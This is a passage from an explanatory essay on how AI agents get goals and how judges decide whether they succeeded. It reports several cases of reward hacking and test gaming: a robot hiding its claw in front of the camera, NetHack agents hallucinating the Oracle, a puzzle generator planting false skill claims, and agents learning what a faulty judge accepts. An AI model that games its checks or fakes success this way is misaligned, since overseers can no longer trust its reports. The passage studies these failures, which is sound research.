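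The most surprising result is in the fourth row, where the researchers added 100 nonsense goals, each a substance with a made-up name, so that nearly nine attempts in ten aimed at something impossible. The score barely fell, and the difference from the third row was not statistically significant. The agent still did a variety of things while pursuing its impossible goals, and the peer still picked out the useful ones. The score depended far more on what the peer counted as an achievement than on what the agent tried to do.

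This is good evidence for selective feedback, but the researchers did the selecting when they wrote the list. The agent chose its own goals only in the sense that it picked from those the peer had already named. The peer also accepts anything that matches a listed phrase at any point in the episode. A desktop peer that checks for "a file named report" would count a file even if the agent deleted it one click later.

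### Having a language model name the task

Researchers can write the list themselves for a kitchen and two experiments with water. Nobody has such a list for all the software on a phone or desktop, and several groups now get the descriptions from a language model.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-ReWalk*, used this approach to produce training data for computer-use agents. Their program opens a random app and walks through it. At each step it picks a type of action, with every type equally likely, and applies it to a random element of the screen. Where the app needs text, a language model writes some. When the walk stops, a language model looks at the final screen and infers a task that a user might want to do from there. The program then attempts that task. Afterwards a model writes an instruction for every step and a description of the whole sequence. The process can continue with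 a related task in another app.

This goes further than hindsight relabelling because the program still has to carry out the inferred task, although the description written at the end is a relabelling. In one example, the program browsed the Settings app, viewed the device details, went back, opened the emergency medical information, typed "Penicillin Allergy" and saved it. Lin and colleagues present this as a rare but coherent task, which it would be for a patient with that allergy, but for anyone else the same clicks would create a false medical record.

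Lin and colleagues filter tasks at several points. Their instructions to the model require each task to have a clear purpose and a definite end state, and rule out vague tasks such as "browse more". A task can't stop halfway, such as at a page of search results, take more than three actions, or involve logging in or sending messages. After the attempt, a language model filters and scores the recorded sequences, and only the better ones are used in training for multi-step tasks. Lin and colleagues also discard any sequence that runs into a login page. They don't report what share of tasks these filters remove.

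The rules exclude vague goals more strictly than pointless ones. "Open twelve windows" would fail because it takes too many actions, but "add Lisbon to the world clock" satisfies every rule, even if the user has no interest in Lisbon. The instructions for the final description also state that a user performed the actions, require the model to name the goal that the user achieved, and forbid hedged wording, so the model will probably attribute a purpose to a sequence of actions that had none.

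The goal may also change during a task. When the program gets stuck, a model assesses whether the task is still feasible and, if not, replaces it with a related one. In one case, a search for a file on the device failed, so the program completed a web search instead. The record is a useful example of recovering from an error, but a user who wanted the file still wouldn't have it.

The method is cheap, at about 4 cents for a sequence with one task and 62 cents for a sequence with four, and it produced more than 50,000 tasks with an average of 22.5 steps. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the data and scored the share of individual steps it got right in recorded phone tasks. On the benchmark GUI-Odyssey, its score rose from 46.3 to 64.2 per cent. On AndroidControl, it rose from 85.0 to 96.3 per cent when the model received an instruction for each step,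 but fell from 69.8 to 66.2 per cent when it received only the overall goal. Practice with inferred goals should help most in that last condition. The model also got better at locating elements on a screen, but Lin and colleagues trained that skill on a separate set of 100,000 examples, so the improvement is little evidence of the tasks' value.

*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) puts similar rules into its instructions to a model, which sees the screens from a random exploration and writes tasks for the agent to learn. The model must phrase the tasks as a user would, without naming any buttons or menus, and they should be activities a real user might want to accomplish, "not artificial button-clicking exercises". It must also imagine different kinds of user and cover a different function with each task.

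*OS-Wizard* (2026) describes a model that proposes goals from a screenshot of a Linux desktop and any available documents about the software. The model may use only what it can see or read there, and it may not repeat an earlier goal or trivially rephrase one. Each goal should be specific, for example by specifying the curve y = x² + 1 instead of any quadratic curve. This makes it easier to check whether the agent reached the goal, but that curve is no more useful than another. The ban on trivial rephrasing still allows "open thirteen windows" after "open twelve windows", because they are different goals, so the model has to recognise that the difference doesn't matter.

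Another approach generates only tasks that a program can check. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) cites EvoCUA (2026) as an example and argues that such training concentrates on finishing tasks and teaches agents little about recognising risks. GUI-ReWalk had a mild version of this problem when some of its walks switched on airplane mode or cut off an app's network access, which spoiled the tasks that followed. A test that checks only whether an agent reached a worthwhile goal will miss any damage it did on the way.

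### Goals that are neither too easy nor impossible

An agent could instead judge goals by difficulty, which it can measure without knowing what anybody wants. Campero and colleagues split their agent into a *student*, which acts, and a *teacher*, which sets goals, in MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles with keys, doors and chests. Each goal is a single tile, and the student reaches it by changing what is there, whether by standing on the tile, picking up a key or opening a door. The test for success only compares the tile with how it looked at the start of the episode.

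The student earns more the sooner it reaches the goal. If it takes t steps, the teacher's reward is

+0.7 if t is at least t*, and −0.3 if t is less than t* or the student never gets there,

where t* is a threshold. A goal next to the student costs the teacher 0.3 points, and so does one behind a door that the student can't open. Whenever the student succeeds ten times in a row at goals that take longer than the threshold, t* goes up by one. In one training run, the teacher began with nearby tiles, moved on to tiles in other rooms, and finally chose tiles that required the student to move obstacles.

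Each puzzle also has a real target, such as a ball in a locked room. On the three hardest puzzles, the agent's average reward for reaching it was 0.54, 0.44 and 0.17, where a quick success earns close to 1. The best of the other methods, random network distillation, scored 0.23 on the first and zero on the other two. The agent's success was erratic across the five runs of each test. For example, one run at 0.85 and four complete failures would produce the average of 0.17 and its reported standard deviation of 0.34.

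Measuring difficulty in steps can favour the wrong goal. Suppose the threshold on the desktop is ten clicks. "Save a report" takes a trained student six clicks, so the teacher loses 0.3 points for proposing it. "Open twelve windows" takes twelve clicks, so the teacher gains 0.7. Once the student can do that reliably and the threshold rises, the teacher moves on to thirteen windows and then fourteen. It can keep finding goals of the right difficulty this way for as long as the desktop allows more windows.

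Campero and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. Once the student could reach the real target easily, the teacher would have had to steer it away towards something harder. They therefore gave both teacher and student the external reward whenever the student reached the real target, even if the teacher had set a different goal. This works because the puzzle comes with a target whose value nobody disputes. Their results show that moderately difficult goals help an agent reach such a target, and the last row of the ScienceWorld table fits this well. Preferring goals that the agent reached about half the time raised the score from 77.8 to 87.3, but those goals came from a set the peer had already selected as relevant.

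### A task-setter that favoured one solver

A threshold on the number of steps is a crude measure of difficulty. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced a subtler one in a method called PAIRED. It trains three networks together. One sets the tasks, by designing mazes for example, and the other two try to solve them. One solver, the *protagonist*, is the agent that the researchers want to train. The other, the *antagonist*, provides a comparison. The task-setter's reward is

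antagonist's score − protagonist's score.

The task-setter gets no reward for a maze with no exit, where both solvers score 0, or for one with the exit next to the entrance, where both score 1. It is rewarded only for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so the antagonist has shown that each rewarded maze is solvable. The difference between their scores is used to estimate *regret*, the gap between the best achievable score and the protagonist's own. In the original experiments, protagonists trained this way coped better with unfamiliar environments than those trained on random ones.

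Dharna and colleagues report that PAIRED's designers also tried it in robotics, where the task-setter could change the resistance of a joint while a solver was moving, but training failed. The task-setter appeared to tell the two solvers apart, making the task easier for the antagonist and pushing noticeably harder against the protagonist. Both the task-setter and the antagonist were training to widen the gap between the solvers' scores, and this unequal treatment widened the gap without producing a useful task.

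The researchers never established how the task-setter told the two solvers apart. The solvers may have developed different postures and movements, making it possible to identify which one was acting from the state alone. Dharna and colleagues speculate that the antagonist may even have learned to return to recognisable states. They call the result collusion, which is a fair description of the incentives but doesn't require either network to represent the other as an ally.

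On a desktop, a task-setter with similar powers could disable the save button whenever the protagonist had a report open. Only the antagonist would then save its report, and the task-setter would earn the full difference between their scores. A designer could prevent this by giving both solvers the same task and fixing it before either starts.

Even then, the difference in scores can be misleading. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) describes a car-racing version in which the task-setter draws a track by placing twelve points. Early on, it found tracks that exploited the protagonist's weaknesses, and the protagonist never recovered. After five million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive round simple circular tracks, which the antagonist found easy despite training with the same algorithm on the same data. The gap in scores kept rewarding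 the task-setter, but the tracks did not become complex and the protagonist learned nothing useful. The paper suggests letting the protagonist imitate the antagonist when this happens. A large gap may mean that a task is instructive, that the task-setter is favouring the antagonist, or that the protagonist has stopped learning, and the task-setter receives the same reward in all three cases.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

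These measures of difficulty contain no information about what people care about. Language models have learned a great deal about this from human writing, and *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used one to filter out tasks an agent could learn but nobody would find interesting. Its main experiment is similar to the problem of the twelve windows.

The experiment took place in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the player collects materials and makes tools. The researchers chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, which repeat an interesting one a given number of times, as in "collect N wood" with N from 2 to 10, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. One version of the agent practised all tasks equally often. A second concentrated on tasks where its success rate was changing, which is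 a form of learning progress. The third did the same, but GPT-3 first sorted the tasks into interesting and boring ones, given a few examples and a list of what the agent could already do. The agent then practised a boring task a thousandth as often as it otherwise would have.

| How the agent chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | All tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 3 | 4 |
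| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and interest | 14 | 82 |

These are medians over ten runs, and a task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20 per cent of the time. Learning progress alone helped a lot, but the agent spent much of its practice on collecting slightly different amounts of wood. The filter removed that distraction. With it, the agent hardly practised the boring tasks but learned more of them, roughly 68 compared with 46, because an agent that can collect wood can usually collect some more.

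The experiment shows that a language model can recognise "the same thing, but more of it", which none of the earlier formulas could do without help. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model can recognise which tasks are worth doing. The researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and the model did almost as well as a filter built from their classification. It also handled two other kinds of redundant task: those that join two others and those that rename one. But a task can be new to the agent, easy to describe and of no use to anybody, such as arranging the icons on a desktop by colour, and a filter for redundancy would not remove it.

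With a fixed list of tasks, the model also doesn't have to write the tests. When it does, a test may not match the task's description, even if the task is clearly interesting. In a second experiment, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 had to invent each task and write the code that checks it. One of its tasks was to slice a potato with a knife. The code checks that the potato is visible, then that the knife is visible, and then that the potato is sliced, but it doesn't check that the agent used the knife. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 turn random tests into words for one of the comparison methods, and it described a test for a knife in a pot as putting a spatula in the pot and a knife in the microwave. An agent given that description would be rewarded for a different goal from the one it read.

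A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), adds a second check. The model that invents tasks can't read the whole archive of earlier tasks, so another query has a model compare each new task with the most similar ones in the archive and judge whether it is still interesting. The paper justifies this partly by observing that judging a solution is often easier for a model than producing one. On the desktop, "open thirteen windows" would now be compared directly with "open twelve windows", which should make the repetition easier to spot.

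### How people build their own goals

The goals people invent for themselves have more structure than a tile or a phrase. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked participants to explore a virtual bedroom full of toys and invent a single-player game. They translated 98 of these games by hand into short programs. Each program has *preferences*, which define what the player should do, and scoring rules. Some also specify how to set up the room or when the game ends. Another program can apply these rules to a recording of someone playing and compute the score, so a goal written this way includes its own test of success.

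The preferences often specify both the result and how the player must reach it. In one game, the player must throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. A test that checked only the final state would also accept a player who walked to the desk and put the block down. The same kind of rule could require an agent to enter the sales figures before it saves the report, and to leave every other document unchanged.

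People also drew on common sense about objects. They threw balls and stacked blocks. A few threw blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls. Five basic structures, such as holding an object, accounted for almost half of everything in the programs, while half of the 126 different structures occurred only once. Much of what looks inventive in these games comes from combining familiar parts in new ways.

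Davidson and colleagues then built a model that generates new games. It learned to score game programs by comparing the 98 real games with randomly damaged copies, and it searched for varied programs with high scores. When 100 people rated the games, they scored generated games of the same broad type as a real one about as highly as the real ones. They rated games of types that no participant had invented about 1.4 points lower for human-likeness on a five-point scale, and about a point lower for fun. The parts of these games made sense individually but sometimes didn't belong together. People tended to find games that the model scored higher more understandable and fun, but less creative and less helpful for learning about the room. An agent that chose its goals by this score would therefore tend to pick typical ones.

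The 98 games may make goals look easier to formalise than they are, because the researchers asked for games with a scoring system and left out those that were unclear or needed too much subjective interpretation. They acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to turn a goal like "I want to do well in school" into a program. The sales report falls between the games and the school goal. A program can compare every figure in it with the accounts, but judging whether the manager learned what she needed from it is closer to judging whether someone is doing well in school.

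## Can a judge tell whether the agent achieved something?

When no simple program can check whether a report's charts are readable or its summary answers the manager's question, designers often use a *judge*, a person or model that looks at what the agent did and decides whether it succeeded.

A judge may do better than a test even where a programmer could write one. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. A task can have too many correct results to list, or an unlimited number, as with "draw a picture". A test has to read an application's internal data, so each application needs its own test code, which may stop working after an update. The right answer can also change, as when a task asks for a company's chief executive and the company appoints a new one.

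Wan and colleagues ran a model judge on about 1,000 recorded attempts, and it disagreed with the hand-written rules on 71 of them. A person who reviewed those 71 without knowing which verdict was the model's agreed with the model on 48. If the reviewer was right, the rules made 48 mistakes on these attempts and the model made 23. Both could have made more, because nobody rechecked the attempts on which they agreed.

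### A claw in front of the camera

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how to train an agent with a human judge. A person watches two short clips of the agent and chooses the better one. These choices train a *reward model*, a network that predicts what the person would prefer. The model's score is the agent's reward. The method needs little human work. For example, 5,000 choices took about five hours.

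When OpenAI announced the method in 2017, it also described a failure. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object while evaluators watched through a camera. The robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp the object. In a flat image, a claw in front of an object looks much the same whether or not it is touching the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

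The evaluators chose sensibly given what they could see. Only the reward guided the robot's learning, as with the boat in CoastRunners. Hovering in the right place takes less precision than closing a claw around an object, so the robot would probably learn to hover first through trial and error.

### The hallucinated Oracle

A success test written as a program can also go by appearances. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained agents to play NetHack, the dungeon game in which some competition entries had camped near the surface. They wanted an intrinsic reward that reflected common sense about good play. The game shows a short message on 10 to 20 per cent of its screens, such as "The door opens." The researchers had Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compare pairs of messages from earlier games and choose the one that suggested better play, or neither.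 A reward model then learned a score r for each message, so that the probability of preferring message 1 to message 2 is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

If the scores are 2 and 1, the first message should win about 73 per cent of the time. While playing, the agent earned the score of each message it saw, but it earned nothing for messages with low scores and less each time it saw the same message again in a game.

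In the hardest task, the agent had to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The task itself paid 50 points on success. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations, but agents trained on both rewards succeeded in about 30 per cent of games. (Dharna and colleagues give 40 per cent in their account of the case.)

When the researchers looked at how the agents played, they found that they almost never left the first level. The agents had learned the following routine:

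1. Survive, for thousands of turns if necessary, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill the mold and eat it, which makes the character hallucinate. The game now draws every monster as some other character.
3. Stay close to another monster without attacking it, and survive if it attacks.
4. Wait until the game happens to draw this monster as the Oracle.

The success test checked whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle, so it registered a success.

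The intrinsic reward taught the agent to fight and stay alive, which it needed to do to meet a yellow mold and outlast the hallucination. The 50-point task reward then reinforced whatever the agent had done before receiving it. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the routine. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because only the two rewards together produced the unwanted behaviour.

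The name is slightly misleading, because the success test was wrong before anyone combined it with another reward. The flaw had seemed harmless only because no agent survived well enough to reveal it. When the researchers stopped counting successes that occurred while the agent was hallucinating, agents with both rewards still performed well, though they succeeded less often.

In another experiment, the researchers reworded their instructions to Llama 2 but kept essentially the same meaning. Agents trained on the resulting reward went down the dungeon and found the real Oracle, even though the faulty test was still in place. A designer who had tried only this wording would have seen no sign of the fault.

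### What the judge gets to see

A judge of a computer-use agent usually works from screenshots. Showing it only the last one takes the least compute. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) does this with Qwen2-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The model receives the user's instruction and the final screenshot, and outputs a verdict on whether the agent completed the task.

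A judge that sees only the last screen can reject a success or accept a failure. It may reject the attempt if the agent saved a correct report and closed it, leaving an empty desktop, and it may accept an attempt in which the agent did nothing if last week's report was already open. Adding the first screenshot would expose the old report, but if the agent deleted a colleague's file in between, neither image would show it.

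A judge can also see the whole attempt. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a screenshot after each action and join the screenshots into a video. To fit enough detail into the model's memory, they remove large uniform areas and parts of the image that haven't changed. They compared several approaches using the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL. The table shows how often the model's verdict was right on recordings from Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Guessing would be right about half the time.

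| What the judge saw | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Last screenshot and a list of actions | 55.0% |
| First and last screenshots and detailed actions | 58.5% |
| Every screenshot at low resolution (two methods) | 48.5% and 50.0% |
| Video, no special training | 69.0% |
| Video, after training as a judge | 84.0% |

Song and colleagues conclude that judges need to see the whole process. But only the last judge in the table was trained for the task, and training raised accuracy by as much as switching from the final screenshot to video. Their video also consists only of screenshots, so it has no more information than a full set of them at the same resolution. It would still miss an error message that appeared and disappeared between two actions.

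More evidence can make a judge worse. Wan and colleagues selected 123 attempts that could each be judged from a single screenshot, and always gave the judge that screenshot. As they added others from the same attempt, the share of accepted attempts that had really succeeded fell from 56 to 45 per cent. Adding the same number of noise images did not reduce performance, so input length was not the problem. The model apparently treated something in the extra screenshots as a sign of success.

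A judge that reads text from the agent can also accept false claims in that text. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another identified the skills each puzzle required. ACES was meant to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began to add comments claiming that a puzzle required skills such as tree traversal, when the code was a simple script that used none of them. The second model copied the claims, and the archive filled up with mislabelled puzzles.

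The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code. Song's judge and Sumyk and Kosovan's judge don't receive the agent's explanations either. But on a desktop, the agent also controls much of what appears on the screen. It could open a text editor and type "Report checked and complete", and the judge would see those words in the screenshot.

### How often judges are wrong

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with careful human ones, and summarise the result with two numbers. *Precision* is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, and *recall* is the share of real successes that the judge accepted.

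*AgentRewardBench*, which Xing Han Lù and colleagues published in 2025, pairs recordings of web agents with human verdicts. According to Wan and colleagues, hand-written rules have 83.8 per cent precision on it but only 55.9 per cent recall, so the rules reject nearly half of the real successes. Later collections also label individual steps. *CUARewardBench* covers 346 key actions, and Wan and colleagues' own *CUAStepBench* covers all 5,634 steps of 278 attempts.

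The judge SeekJudge divides its work among four copies of one 9-billion-parameter model. One describes in text how the screen changed at each step. Another identifies what the agent clicked on. The third reads the resulting timeline and, if it needs more evidence, queries the fourth about a particular screenshot. The fourth receives only that image. After at most eight rounds, the third copy scores the attempt on seven scales, such as progress and the strength of the evidence for failure, and a small statistical model combines these into one score. SeekJudge was trained on about 11,000 recordings that larger models had judged. On *AgentRewardBench* it has a precision of 74.2 per cent and a recall of 79.2 per cent.

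*CUAStepBench* is harder because the researchers kept the attempts on which an earlier version of their judge gave uncertain verdicts. The published results imply that it contains 145 successes and 133 failures, and the last column is calculated from these counts.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 84% | 23% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 70% | 11% |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 61% | 18% |
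| SeekJudge | 81% | 40% |

The expert saw the same instructions, screenshots and actions as the models and still accepted almost a quarter of the failures. Some attempts are hard to judge from the screen. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was the strictest judge, but it also helped to audit the human labels, which may bias the results slightly in its favour. It costs about a hundred times as much to run as the other model judges, which is a serious drawback when every training attempt has to be judged.

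Song's trained video judge has a precision of 82.9 per cent and a recall of 87.7 per cent on 789 recordings from four kinds of system, but many of the failures are artificial. Most available recordings show people or agents succeeding, so the researchers created failures by having GPT-5.2 write plausible instructions that did not match the recordings. A judge can learn from such pairs to detect that an agent changed the font when the user wanted a new margin. It learns less about an agent that nearly managed to set the margin, and nothing about one whose training has rewarded it for looking successful.

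### When most rewarded attempts are failures

A judge that scores well on a test with equal numbers of successes and failures can still reward mostly failures when successes are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 50. If the judge rewards 90 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures, it rewards 45 successes and 95 failures. Only 32 per cent of the rewarded attempts succeeded.

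This is the *base-rate problem*. If half of the attempts had succeeded, the same judge would have passed 450 successes and 50 failures, for a precision of 90 per cent. When only one attempt in 20 succeeds, the judge can reach that precision only if it passes no more than five of the 950 failures, or about 0.5 per cent.

Half of the recordings in Song's test are successes. The reported precision and recall imply that the judge accepts about 18 per cent of failures. If an agent succeeded in 50 of 1,000 attempts, the judge would accept about 44 successes and 171 failures, so its precision would fall from 83 to 20 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because real failures may be easier or harder to recognise than the artificial ones in the test.

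Such low success rates do occur. The agent that Sumyk and Kosovan trained started at 8.4 per cent on a set of Mac tasks. Whatever the average, there may also be tasks that the agent never completes, and every reward on those is a mistake. The judge's precision is therefore lowest on the tasks where the agent has most to learn.

### What training does with the mistakes

Sumyk and Kosovan point out that wrongly accepting a failure does more harm than wrongly rejecting a success. Accepting a failure teaches the agent to repeat it, whereas rejecting a success mostly slows learning, because the agent misses a reward it should have had.

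How much this matters depends on what the accepted failures have in common. Suppose 50 of the 950 failures save an empty report and leave the message "Saved" on the screen, and the judge accepts all 50. It also accepts 45 of the other 900, so the total is still 95. In a simplified form of training, each kind of attempt makes up the same share of the next round as it did of the accepted attempts in the current one.

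| Round | Real reports | Empty reports | Other failures | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% | 90% | 14% |
| 1 | 32% | 36% | 32% | 66% |
| 2 | 44% | 54% | 2% | 93% |
| 3 | 42% | 58% | 0% | 96% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% | 0% | 97% |
| 20 | 11% | 89% | 0% | 99% |

Real reports become more common at first, because nearly all other attempts get no reward. They then decline, because the judge accepts 90 per cent of them but all of the empty reports. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a designer who looked only at that number would think training was going well.

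If the judge instead accepted 10 per cent of every kind of failure, its precision would still start at 32 per cent. But real reports would make up 32 per cent of attempts after one round, 81 per cent after two and 97 per cent after three. So low precision alone doesn't ruin training. The danger arises when the agent can produce a kind of failure that the judge accepts more often than real success.

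Wan and colleagues measured something close to this. They trained agents with different judges and checked the same attempts against hand-written rules that did not affect the reward. The table shows how much the acceptance rate changed over 75 training steps, in percentage points, averaged over three groups of desktop tasks.

| Judge used as the reward | Accepted by the judge | Accepted by the rules |
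|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | +30.1 | +5.1 |
| SeekJudge | +13.7 | +9.5 |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 | +5.0 |

With CUAJudge, the rules did not confirm 25 of the 30 points. Some of those attempts may have been successes that the rules missed. But CUAJudge accepted fewer attempts than the rules at the start and many more at the end, which suggests that the agent learned to produce what this particular judge would accept.

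A model judge can still be a useful source of reward. On new tasks, again scored by the rules, agents trained with SeekJudge succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often than agents trained on the rules, with a standard error of 1.15 points. SeekJudge partly depended on the rules, because the researchers had adjusted its final scoring step using about 1,000 attempts labelled using the rules. In the one setting where they removed this adjustment, SeekJudge kept most of its lead, with a success rate of 36.5 per cent against 30.4 per cent for agents trained on the rules.

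Dharna and colleagues describe a more extreme example, in which Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model for too long against a reward model that scored how positive a text was. The language model steered stories towards a wedding party, however they opened. In at least one case, it ended the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano suggested that the reward model was a weak predictor of sentiment and was more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

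The optimiser can be something other than the agent. Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, and a classifier scored each answer. Some of the prompts were so unusual that the classifier labelled safe answers as unsafe. The search kept those prompts because they scored well, and the collection filled up with attacks that did not work.

Sumyk and Kosovan try to correct the reward for the judge's errors. They first measure its error rates on a separate set of tasks with human labels. If m is the share of successes it misses and f is the share of failures it accepts, the corrected reward is

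(verdict − f) / (1 − m − f),

where the verdict is 1 or 0. With m and f both at 10 per cent, an accepted attempt earns 1.125 and a rejected one −0.125. On average, a real success then earns 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and a failure earns 0. Over the 1,000 attempts, the total is 140 × 1.125 − 860 × 0.125 = 50, which is exactly the number of real successes.

The total is right, but each of the 95 accepted failures still earns 1.125, the same as a real success. The formula only rescales the verdict and shifts it by a constant, so if all attempts are the same length, it ranks any two policies in the same order as the uncorrected verdict. An agent that saves empty reports would still come out ahead.

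In their experiments, the correction nevertheless helped. With a separate agent for each operating system, success rates on the Mac tasks rose from 8.4 per cent to 20.3 per cent with the corrected reward and 14.9 per cent with the uncorrected verdict. The corrected reward also gave higher success rates on Windows tasks (44.2 per cent against 35.7) and Linux tasks (43.2 against 41.8). Some of the gain may come from the size of the training updates, which the correction changes, or from chance, since they report a single figure for each setting. They also warn that a judge's error rates may shift as the agent improves and reaches different screens. For example, if the agent learned to save empty reports, the old estimate of f would be too low.

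### Following the instruction and serving the user

All these judges decide whether the agent carried out an instruction, but the user may have wanted more than the instruction mentions. Suppose the instruction is to save this month's sales report in the shared folder, and the agent saves a correct report over last month's. The agent has done what the user asked, but the user has lost last month's report.

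A language model can guess many such unstated wishes, such as keeping old reports, because most people share them. It can't know whether this particular manager wants the figures rounded. The accuracy scores don't measure how well a judge guesses these wishes, because the human labels come from annotators who didn't ask for the report and also have only the instruction and the recording.

Impossible instructions raise a related problem. If this month's accounts are missing, the agent helps most by stopping and telling the user. A judge that looks only for completion doesn't reward this but might pass a report with invented figures, so training would favour inventing them. SeekJudge scores whether a goal is impossible or ambiguous, but the version used in training reasonably leaves out these two scores, because they are the same for every attempt at a task and can't show which attempt was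 better. Still, none of the five remaining scores directly credits an agent for recognising that it should stop.

Judging each step could catch damage along the way, such as the overwritten file. SeekJudge sorts steps into nine classes, three of them harmful, and adds the average step score to the reward. But on the hard recordings it found only a third of the wrong steps. Averaging also means that one destructive click lowers the step score only a tenth as much in a fifty-step attempt as in a five-step one, although the user loses the same file.

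## Do more capable agents exploit a faulty criterion more?

More capable agents could exploit a faulty criterion either more or less often. If a judge accepts empty reports, for example, the fault does no harm until an agent saves one, which an agent that clicks at random will rarely do. A more capable agent may find this shortcut quickly, but it may also be able to write the report and realise that nobody wants an empty file.

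One hypothesis, which we can call the *search hypothesis*, is that a stronger agent exploits a faulty criterion more because it finds more ways to satisfy it, including ways the designer overlooked. Another, the *understanding hypothesis*, is that a stronger agent exploits it less because it can do the work honestly and can recognise a shortcut as unwanted. Both could be partly right, since an agent might get better at finding shortcuts and at recognising them. The understanding hypothesis can't apply to an agent like the one steering the boat in CoastRunners, which had no information about the intended goal.

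### What evidence would separate the two hypotheses?

Success rates can't separate the search hypothesis from the understanding hypothesis, because an agent that exploits the test also counts as successful. A useful experiment gives agents of different strength the same task and the same faulty criterion, and records exploits separately from successes. If the search hypothesis is right, exploits should become more common as agents get stronger. If the understanding hypothesis is right, exploits should become rarer on tasks of fixed difficulty, return when the tasks become too hard to do honestly, and almost disappear when the instructions forbid them.

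The reasoning behind the search hypothesis can be put in a formula from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which splits a faulty reward into two parts:

r = αq + (1 − α)s.

Here q is how acceptable the output really is, s is a feature that the reward wrongly credits, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent can produce a plain report with correct figures (q = 1, s = 0) or an attractive one with wrong figures (q = 0, s = 1). If α is 0.4, the plain report earns a reward of 0.4 and the attractive one 0.6. Suppose also that the agent starts out producing both equally often, and that training multiplies the probability of each by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is its reward and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. The attractive report then makes up 55 per cent of the output at λ = 1, 88 per cent at λ = 0.1 and 98 per cent at λ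 = 0.05.

If α were 0.6, the same pressure would favour the correct report just as strongly. We can't work out from the formula how often a real reward favours the wrong report.

### Agents that know only their reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit a faulty reward more. They used nine faulty rewards in four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each faulty reward and then measured how well they did on the true one. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In separate tests they varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

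The true reward fell for five of the nine faulty rewards. In four of those cases it fell suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*.

In one traffic simulation, for example, the agent controlled cars that were joining a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped cars made no progress.

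The other ways of increasing capability had similar effects. With finer control over acceleration, the traffic agent earned about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward. In Riverraid, longer training on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth flying first raised the true reward and later lowered it.

The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, including some in which the true reward later fell. A designer who checked a weak agent's behaviour could therefore easily have concluded that the proxy was sound.

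More capable agents did not always do worse, however. In another Riverraid test, the proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints. (Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which also counted as staying alive without shooting.)

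The figure of five out of nine depends partly on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, the larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a fall in true reward because they defined that reward by the patient's costs. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might disagree. The researchers also designed the nine rewards themselves, so the figure doesn't estimate how often rewards used in practice fail.

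These results support the search hypothesis for agents that learn from a reward alone. They can't test the understanding hypothesis, because the traffic agent had no more information about the intended goal than the boat agent did.

### Do stronger language models cheat more?

Language models are a better test because they can read instructions and have learned from human writing what people usually want. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models practical computing tasks, such as searching logs, reconstructing lost records and making a program run faster. Each model could use a command line and Python. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. The software recorded every command each model ran and every file it read, and fixed rules determined whether it had used an exploit.

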